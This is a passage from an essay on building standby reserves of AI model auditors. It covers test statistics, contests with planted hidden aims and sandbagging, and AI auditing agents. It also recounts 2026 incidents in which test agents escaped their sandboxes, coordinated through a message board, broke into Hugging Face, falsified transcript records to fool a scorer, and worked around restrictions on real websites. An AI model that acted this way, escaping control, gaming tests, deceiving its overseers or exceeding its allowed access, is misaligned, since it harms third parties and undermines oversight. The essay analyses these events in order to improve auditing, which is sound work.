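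PJM narrowly avoided blackouts, but its southern neighbours Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority had to cut off customers in rotation. If 100 equal plants each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing 24 at once would be less than one in a billion. But the failures in the storm had a common cause, because the same cold froze equipment at many plants and reduced the gas supply to others. A joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the grid reliability organization NERC found that most of the plants that froze did so at temperatures their operators had said they could withstand.

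The rules now rely more on tests. In January 2024 the regulator approved changes that require PJM's plants to prove what they can do in winter and allow PJM to order trial starts. PJM met record winter demand in January 2025 with far fewer failures. Better testing may have helped, but the weather was different and PJM had also started preparing plants earlier. An equivalent test for an auditing firm on standby would be to call it in during a week when its other clients are also busy. A penalty clause alone might simply deter small firms from signing.

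### How much a passed test proves

Suppose each test has the same unknown chance f of failure, independent of the others. The chance of passing n in a row is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
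|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

The six perfect activations of 1993 were thus compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, even if the ships had been typical. With six failures in 33 in 2019, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%, so nobody could tell whether the fleet met its 80% target.

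If an agency calls 300 experts one morning and all of them answer, it has tested 300 people but has tested its call-up system only once. That system might still fail next time and reach nobody.

The bound also applies only to emergencies that resemble the tests. Suppose a reserve has passed ten drills, but half of all emergencies would be of a kind it has never practised, such as one in which its own AI tools are suspect. The drills provide no information about that half, so the failure rate there could be 100%. The overall upper bound is then half of 26% plus half of 100%, or 63%. Passing ten more drills of the same kind would lower it only to 57%, whereas a single failed drill of the other kind would be far more informative.

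### AI emergency exercises so far

Governments have rehearsed AI emergencies mostly through tabletop exercises. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024 and drew on them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about such incidents between companies and agencies. Following the playbook is voluntary. It covers cybersecurity, so it wouldn't include instructions for searching a model for a hidden aim.

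In 2025, the think tank RAND ran exercises in which players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, a "robot insurgency", the players spent much of their early discussion on who or what was responsible for the attacks. Real advisers would presumably ask model auditors the same question. An exercise like this can show that decision-makers will want an answer within hours, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could provide one.

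AI companies have disclosed less about their drills. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic committed to running exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights. No AI company appears to have published the results of a surprise call-up of auditors, so it is hard to tell what changes company drills have led to.

### A test programme for model auditors

Suppose an agency pays 200 experts $20,000 a year each to be on standby. Four times a year, on a date that only two people know, it draws 24 names at random from the full list and calls them. It tells them at once that this is an exercise, because a rumour of a real emergency could do damage. Some people may skip a drill but come in a real crisis, while others may be able to spare three days for a drill but not two weeks for a crisis, so turnout could be lower or higher than in a real emergency.

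Those who manage to get a working account form teams of three and receive a model they have never seen. An outside group has trained a hidden aim into most of the models, as researchers have already done for blind auditing contests. It leaves at least one model clean so that a team can't get full marks by always reporting a hidden aim. The teams have 72 hours to say what they found, how sure they are and whether they would let the model run. In one exercise a year, they also have to work without their usual AI tools.

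The outside group fixes the scoring rules and seals the answers before anyone is called. It sends the scores directly to whoever would rely on the reserve in an emergency, because the pool's manager has the same reason to score generously as the ships' contractors did. It should also change the kind of fault it plants each time. Planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and auditors could learn to recognize the planters' habits, as the Guard's tank crews learned where their targets were.

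Suppose that 12 of the 24 people get to work and form four teams, three of which have a model with a hidden aim. The repairs might look like this:

| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people didn't answer, mostly because of old phone numbers | Pool manager | One week | Call everyone on the list |
| Four couldn't get leave from their employers | Contracts lawyer | Three months | Call them again without warning |
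| Three had expired accounts | Developer's security team | Two weeks | Have every member log in |
| Two of the three hidden aims went unnoticed | Head of training | Two months | New teams, with a different hidden aim |

An owner can close a fault only by passing the check, and overdue repairs go to the head of the agency. Under these rules, a department could not have called a Cygnus recommendation "taken forward" without finishing it.

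Half of the 24 people called were ready, but the sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 31% to 69%. Four such exercises narrow the range to 40% to 60%, provided readiness hasn't changed much during the year. The teams' ability to find hidden aims is harder to measure. Even if they found all 12 of a year's planted aims, their true miss rate could be as high as 22%. The agency should use these exercises mainly to discover what goes wrong, and be cautious about any success rate it quotes.

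### The costs of testing

Each exercise uses 36 days of the teams' time. If preparing and scoring it takes another 40 days, a year's programme needs about 300 auditor days. At $400,000 for an auditor's year, that costs roughly $470,000, which adds 12% to the $4 million in fees. Under the stocking rule, the programme pays for itself if the repairs raise the ready fraction from 50% to 56%, and fixing phone numbers and expired accounts might be enough to do that.

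Tests are easy to cut when money is short. In 1993 it cost about $0.8 million to activate a reserve ship and lay it up again, so the 93 test activations planned for fiscal year 1994 would have cost $74 million, more than half of the fleet's requested budget of $136 million. The Maritime Administration reduced them to 32. It thought the smaller budget would not greatly harm readiness, and it may have been right, but running fewer tests also made the agency less likely to notice if readiness did suffer.

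Frequent tests can wear people out. Monthly resuscitation practice led to dropouts in some studies, and frequent deployments helped burn out FEMA's responders. In the programme above, a member can expect a call about once every two years, which seems tolerable. The agency could check phone numbers and accounts every month, since this takes only minutes. The full exercise also occupies permanent staff, so the agency needs a code word that ends it immediately if a real emergency begins. If two exercises in a row reveal the same fault, the agency should postpone the third and spend the money on the repair.

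## Trials of fast model auditing by people and by AI

A surprise test of model auditors needs a model with a known fault, so that their findings can be checked. Researchers have run several contests on such models since 2025, and the results are the best available evidence of what a standby team could learn in hours or days. Before then, the closest thing to a rehearsal was REMIX, a month in winter 2022–23 when Redwood Research had a large group study the internals of language models.

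### Newcomers working in parallel

Redwood planned for 30 to 50 participants and didn't require experience in interpretability. It had software and a curriculum ready, but still set aside the first week for training. Participants would learn the software on Monday, try causal scrubbing on Wednesday and repeat one of Redwood's own analyses on Friday. Small groups would then investigate new behaviours. Redwood also wanted team leaders who would arrive early and stay for about two months. The same course would take up half of a two-week emergency, which is a good reason to hold it beforehand.

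Redwood intended causal scrubbing to keep the work of so many beginners reliable, and planned to require it for all serious work that participants submitted for review. An explanation of a model's behaviour implies that certain changes inside the model should make no difference, and causal scrubbing tests whether that is true. Suppose a model correctly completes "Tom and Mary went home and Mary gave a book to" with "Tom", and a participant thinks that one part of the network only registers which name occurs twice. The algorithm runs the model on a different sentence in which Mary also occurs twice, copies that part's activity into the first run, and checks whether the model still answers "Tom". If the answer changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it doesn't, the explanation passes, but it may still be too vague to be useful, since an explanation in which every detail matters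 permits no swaps and so can't fail.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood thought the research might be worth doing for its own sake, but he saw strong reasons for scepticism, and part of the justification for the work was that it trained people. He called it "streetlight interpretability" because Redwood had chosen behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. Auditors would not have that choice in an emergency. When Redwood's researchers looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical.

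Redwood Research's later description of REMIX lists the programme's aims but no results, so REMIX is better evidence of how much preparation a crowd needs than of what it can find. Money did not always seem to be the main limit in later discussions of how to expand the field. Beginners may need a mentor, and they need research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Causal scrubbing helps a supervisor reject bad answers, but someone experienced still has to decide what newcomers should investigate.

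### Contests with a planted fault

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training, and not to admit this. The training included invented documents about the biases. Four teams that knew nothing about the training then looked for anything worrying in the model. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the hidden aim. Their methods included examining the network's internals, provoking the model with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

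That contest had no clean model, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that included clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were clean. To confuse the auditors, the red team could also give any model harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

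A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internals. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three clean models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all of them. For a team of four, the two phases total seven and a half working days per person, which is close to what a reserve might manage in a two-week emergency.

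False alarms are a serious problem if most suspicions are unfounded. Suppose that one in ten suspected models has a hidden aim, and that auditors catch 90% of those but also accuse 30% of the clean models. Out of 100 suspected models, they would accuse nine correctly and 27 wrongly, so if a government shut down every model they accused, three out of four shutdowns would be mistakes.

A much quicker audit succeeded in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to avoid detection. The team mixed these models with two clean ones, and an automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the agent's results, read some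 of the transcripts it rated most worrying, and correctly identified all five models within two hours. Reading every transcript at two minutes each would have taken about 70 hours.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually but left them out of its overall report. The transcripts also hardly affected the average scores, because the clean models in this contest misbehaved a good deal too. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have been enough to expose the saboteurs if the clean models had behaved as well as the version Anthropic sells.

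The saboteurs' openness probably explains most of the contrast with the British result. Bowman's experience may also have helped. A reservist who hadn't audited a model for a year would presumably have needed longer.

### Access and headcount

In the 2025 contest, the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data. That is only one team, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. But Taylor and colleagues also found that access made a difference. When the blue team was allowed to train the models, it caught a sandbagger it had missed before, with half as many hours. A single worked example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance.

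The same training sometimes improved the clean models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model had sandbagged. Removal is enough for some decisions, such as when an agency needs to know how dangerous a model could be. The agency can train the model on a few examples and test it again without determining whether it had been sandbagging.

None of these contests compared large teams with small ones, so they can't show that extra people would be useless. They do suggest that a reserve's contracts should give its auditors the model's weights, its training data and permission to train copies of it. Developers will reasonably worry about theft, so the auditors may have to work on the developer's own computers and should practise there.

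### Auditing by AI agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that the company built in 2025. One investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had given to the human teams and found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, just four copies would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Extra copies therefore seem to help less than independent attempts would, although some of the shortfall may come from choosing the wrong finding when pooling them. Anthropic had also developed the agent on the same model, so both figures may be too high.

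Like the human teams, the agent depended on access, and it succeeded mainly because it had tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Of the other two agents, one wrote tests for behaviours researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

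*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark built from one of Meta's Llama models. It covers 14 planted habits, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Combining two ways of planting each habit with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. With ordinary chat access, it identified the habit in 35.5% of runs.

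The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many different opening texts, had the suspect continue them, and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it didn't use the method in two thirds of runs. Another tool altered the suspect's internals to make it more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

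Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An institution that tested its agents only on the easiest type would overestimate its readiness, a risk Sheshadri and colleagues warn about. Newer and larger AI models would probably do better than Haiku, but the investigator was also allowed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. In an emergency, somebody would have to investigate the wrong ones too.

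| Trial | Auditor | Result | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, 2025 | Four human teams | Three succeeded | None included |
| The same hidden aim, 2025 | AI agent | 13% alone, 42% with pooled copies | None included |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Three or four people, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models judged correctly | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same team, 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 judged correctly | At least 2 of 3 |
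| Open sabotage, 2026 | One expert with an AI agent, two hours | 5 of 5 judged correctly | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agent | 35.5% with chat only, 58% with the best tool | None included |

All these faults were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that habits from such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults could also be harder to find. A model that worked out for itself why it should hide an ability might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas their models had no such reasoning.

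Auditing tools change quickly. Publications on Anthropic's alignment blog include an open-source auditing agent from October 2025, a method from December for training models to describe their own internal activity, a new version of the auditing agent from January 2026, and a method from April for training models to report habits they have picked up. A reservist who trained in October 2025 and returned six months later would have had three new tools to learn. Any of these might have become obsolete since, so reservists should probably learn whichever tools the permanent team uses every week.

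### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

Auditing also involves a lot of ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of that work its agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

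The rates differed widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. In an alignment emergency, watching transcripts for anomalies may be more like monitoring training runs, and setting up a suspect model on isolated computers may be more like writing that code. The comparison is loose because OpenAI wasn't measuring audits.

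Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents, as OpenAI cautioned. People who can step in when an agent gets stuck could still make a large difference. If an investigation has five tasks of two to four hours, each depending on the last, and agents have an independent 46% chance of completing each, they would complete all five without help only 2% of the time. At 90% per task, they would do so 59% of the time, so the need for people could shrink quickly if the rates keep rising.

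AI agents' research judgement seems to be improving more slowly than their execution. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said an AI tool had helped produce key insights for its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

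### The case for relying on AI labour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that people should try very hard to automate alignment research because humans are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, there may not be enough time for that work. The same applies in an emergency. A developer with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an auditing agent in the time it takes to telephone one reservist. The copies also don't resign, need leave from an employer, or forget procedures between emergencies.

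Evidence also suggests that agents can do more than routine work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its autonomous agents had outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best agents for three months.

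The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, while a human auditor on $400,000 a year costs about $1,600 per working day. The $2,400 covered several agents running at once, though, and an institution that keeps an auditing agent for emergencies pays for most of the computing only when it uses the agent. Reserving computing power in advance would add to the cost.

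An institution still needs someone who can judge the agents' work. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical research, which people can check by experiment, and less so about conceptual research, where the main test is whether other people find the argument convincing. Much of an audit is easy to check. If an agent finds a transcript in which a model deletes evidence, a person can read it in a minute. An agent's report that it searched everywhere and found nothing is far harder to check, and officials may need that assurance before they allow a restart.

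Fast work can also leave a backlog of results to check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI had formal versions of many of its proofs, which a computer can check, but no such checker exists for the claim that a model has no hidden aim.

OpenAI has not replaced its safety staff with agents. Its tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents may have made each of these people more productive, but OpenAI evidently still wanted more people working on safety despite its vast supply of AI labour.

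### When the auditor may share the fault

The strongest reason to keep people as auditors is the risk of a common-cause failure, in which an AI auditor shares the hidden aim of the model it audits. Copies of that model probably have the same aim, and models built from it or trained on its output might too. Anthropic's blog summarizes a 2025 study in which language models passed traits to other models through hidden signals in training data. Training on even innocent-looking reasoning from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the riskiest auditors are those that share a base model with the model they audit.

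Models have also undermined safety work in practice. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could subtly underperform on machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. Its case studies from July 2026 include a frontier model falsifying labels in AI monitoring. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October on two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. None of this proves that the models were protecting one another, and some cases may be simple mistakes, though a false label does the same damage either way.

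Adding more copies of a model doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. Suppose each family of models has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to see a particular fault, and that otherwise each copy has a 50% chance of missing it. Ten copies from one family will all miss the fault 10.1% of the time, and a thousand copies will still all miss it about 10% of the time. Five copies from each of two families with independent blind spots will all miss it only 1.6% of the time.

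One remedy is therefore to use auditors from another developer. This is technically possible, since a Claude model audited a Llama model in AuditBench. Anthropic and OpenAI also evaluated each other's models in 2025, so rivals can agree on access when they have time to plan. However, the blind spots of different developers' models may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text, and the July 2026 case studies of misbehaviour involved models from several companies. If the two model families in the example always shared their blind spots, adding the second would achieve almost nothing.

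Another option is to audit with an older model that people have used for years without trouble. It can't have learned anything from a successor that didn't exist when its developer trained it, though the successor may have inherited a fault from it. The older model may also be too weak. In the sandbagging contest, the auditors could compare the suspects with a weaker model they knew was clean, but the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. There is little direct evidence on whether an old model can audit a much more capable one that is trying to hide something. An institution could test this by including its older models in the contests it holds for human auditors.

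People can also check an AI auditor by mixing transcripts with known faults into the ones it reads. If it misses many of them, they should stop using it. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the auditor might recognize the planted transcripts, or might miss only a fault it shares with the model being audited. Some of the people should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts the AI has cleared.

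### How many people would still be needed

The stocking rule gives a rough idea of how far AI labour could shrink a human reserve. In the running example, the best enrolment for an institution with a ready fraction of 40% was 1,250 people. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of the work in four emergencies out of five, but in the fifth nobody can trust any available AI and people have to do everything. The best enrolment then falls to about 150. If AI is untrustworthy in three emergencies out of five, the best enrolment is about 420.

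In emergencies where people have to work alone, about 60 members of a pool of 150 would be ready, leaving the institution some 440 people short on average. The rule allows this shortfall because such emergencies are rare in the example and because it counts each missing person as an equal loss. An institution that feared a catastrophe if nobody could audit the model would want a larger pool, or would at least spend more on making sure its best people came.

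The members would also need different skills than a crowd reading transcripts would. In most emergencies they would direct AI agents, check the findings and decide what to believe, as Bowman did. In other emergencies they would have to work without the agents, so they need to practice auditing by hand regularly, even if it makes no sense to work that way ordinarily.

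## How the AI incidents of 2026 were staffed

OpenAI faced an alignment emergency in July 2026. AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments, exchanged discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and broke into Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to cheat on the test. Neither company appears to have had alignment auditors in reserve. The response came from their own staff, outside security firms and three researchers sent by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

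### Alerts that didn't stop the tests

The first sign came in late May, weeks before the break-in, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders correctly traced it to test agents that were passing messages through an internal software service, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over the service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response didn't know about the message board.

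The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

More responders probably would not have helped in June, because the people on call had already found the message board. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the alert may have looked routine. The staff needed a rule for when such a finding should stop a test, and a reliable way to tell the people handling the next incident about it. RAND had pointed out the lack of clear thresholds a year earlier.

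All three alerts came on a weekend, and so did the first two days of the break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

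The new rule requires people who can judge an agent's behaviour within half an hour, at any time of day or night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays, so one post in each of the three teams would take about 13. An on-call rota needs fewer people because most nights will be quiet, but everyone on it has to be able to make that judgement.

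OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at spotting the behaviour involved. The monitors could do worse on a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

### How the two companies responded

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It also brought in outside forensic specialists. It could close the security holes, replace stolen passwords and rebuild the affected machines without finding out why the agents had attacked.

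Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. It advises others to have such a model checked and ready before an incident. SANS, a company that sells security training, gives the same advice and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider does not replace a tested model.

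OpenAI had more to contain, because the agents had also attacked its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Teams from across the company joined the response, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. OpenAI also delayed some of its most important training runs.

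By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. Six days later they found another version still in use. It had little traffic, but an emergency team relying on the first report would have wrongly thought the models were contained. A developer could test in advance whether its staff can find every running copy of a model by asking them to list the copies and then searching for any they missed.

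### Three researchers and a million entries

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work in unusual detail.

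Some preparation had made the quick start easier. METR had just published a description of how outsiders might investigate such an incident, and six of the seven questions in its agreement with OpenAI were close to ones in that description. Ord's argument supports doing this kind of general work early, since its usefulness didn't depend on anyone predicting the incident.

The agreement covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test contributed. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the earlier use of message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's systems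 went unexamined.

The researchers received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up some 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also received transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but most of these came only on the last visit:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Limit on AI use, tokens per minute | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
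| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but not of how well they had coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | A chronology, the agents' large joint projects, and the discovery of falsified records |

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records. Some agents had learned to make it look as though they had run a different command, because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

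The investigators could at least check the transcripts against the message board. Out of 100 randomly chosen messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. Reservists should practise comparing separate records like this, since an exercise in which every log is accurate would teach them to trust logs too much.

### Help from a model that took part

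The researchers relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Safety filters hindered this work too, until OpenAI turned them off for the investigation.

The AI analysts made mistakes that their supervisors didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. When an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as innocent, the analyst didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

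A model from a different developer would have reduced this common-cause risk. Sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor would have been awkward, but Hugging Face had just shown that investigators can run a downloadable model on a company's own computers. A standby contract should name the outside models the auditors may use, and the developer should install at least one of them in advance.

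### Reading the transcripts by hand

Nobody could have read the transcripts in the time available. OpenAI withheld their exact length, but the researchers say that many ran to many millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The figures in the table are based on three quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 250 words a minute with no pauses to think or take notes, and 80 working hours in two weeks.

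| Average length of a transcript | Hours to read one | Hours to read all 1,300 | Readers needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50 | 65,000 | About 810 |
| 3 million tokens | 150 | 195,000 | About 2,440 |
| 10 million tokens | 500 | 650,000 | About 8,130 |

In the middle case, one person couldn't finish a single transcript in two weeks, and reading all of them would take nearly a century of full-time work. At $200 an hour, or $400,000 a year per auditor, that would cost $39 million. The researchers instead used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free, to search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. A reserve of people trained to read whole transcripts would therefore have been trained for the wrong task.

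The message board was more manageable. At 30 seconds each, its 63,000 messages would have taken 525 hours to read, or about two weeks for seven people. But the messages were often hard to understand without the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them, so readers would probably have needed much longer or had to skip a lot.

Using AI also gave the researchers more to read. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which would take one person most of a working week to read once, without checking anything. The researchers didn't have time to take in much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches. Those three covered large joint projects, how the agents organized their teams, and how they evaded security checks.

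### More people, more access or more time

Better access would probably have helped the most. When the researchers checked the smaller set of transcripts in early August, they identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI's later, larger check suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. Doubling the team to six people at that point would have left the evidence just as incomplete. The falsified records were found only during the third visit, after the researchers had received the larger set.

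This comparison is confounded, since by then they also had several days' experience and a higher limit on AI use. The higher limit alone could matter in a short visit. If transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, running all of them through a model 12 times would take about 20 hours at the first limit and two hours at the last.

Part of the access problem was delay. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader collection of data. OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial time and chose to continue with the existing data. The researchers did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until twelve days later, on 15 August, and it was narrower than what they had proposed. A delay that long would use up most of a two-week emergency. The job took 28 days from agreement to publication, and most of the days away from OpenAI went into writing, waiting for data and responding to OpenAI's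 comments.

Once the full data arrived, a few extra experienced researchers could have helped by reading the neglected analysis and checking more of the AI's work. But if a reserve had sent 50, three people could hardly have supervised them and finished their own report.

Nobody could query the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). This was a considerable loss, since auditors in the planted-fault contests did better when they had more access to the suspect model. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is still a reasonable first step. A developer could keep an isolated copy for auditors if, before the emergency, it had built an environment secure enough to run it.

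### Criticism of the terms

Some people in the alignment field were glad that OpenAI had let outsiders in but thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. They also objected that OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, for example, although the private version of the report had over 100. The harshest critics said no other industry would call this an independent investigation, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted a body more like the American air crash investigators, whom an airline can't turn away.

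Wijk and colleagues replied to some of this in advance. They said that they took no payment apart from free use of AI, and that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They added that OpenAI had invited them back twice and shared much more data than it first planned to. But they admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgements while drafting and negotiating redactions. They called the exercise an excellent precedent, though they have an interest in saying so, since METR and Redwood would like more such invitations.

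The report included embarrassing findings even though OpenAI controlled the text. It said that about 700 agents joined the attack and none tried to alert a human. In July OpenAI had described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A developer that only hid the solutions would therefore have left the stronger motive in place.

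The limits on scope did more harm, at least for learning about response capacity. The decision of 27 June, the resumption of the tests and the overlooked copy of the model are public because OpenAI chose to disclose them, and METR had no mandate to check that account. As Platformer noted, OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail. Another company could have a similar emergency and publish nothing, so these lessons may come mainly from the companies most willing to disclose them.

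### Anthropic's review in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a less serious set of incidents. During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agencies' sites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

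The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". At OpenAI, a similar time, 54 days, passed between the unauthorized internet access of 26 May and the alert of 19 July that stopped its tests.

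A larger emergency team might have made Anthropic's review faster, but the review couldn't have started before somebody noticed a problem. Detection therefore needs people or monitors at work every day, which a reserve can't replace. Anthropic was also reporting on its own models, so the judgement that little harm was done has the same weakness as the captains' reports on the readiness of their ships.

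### Auditors on site

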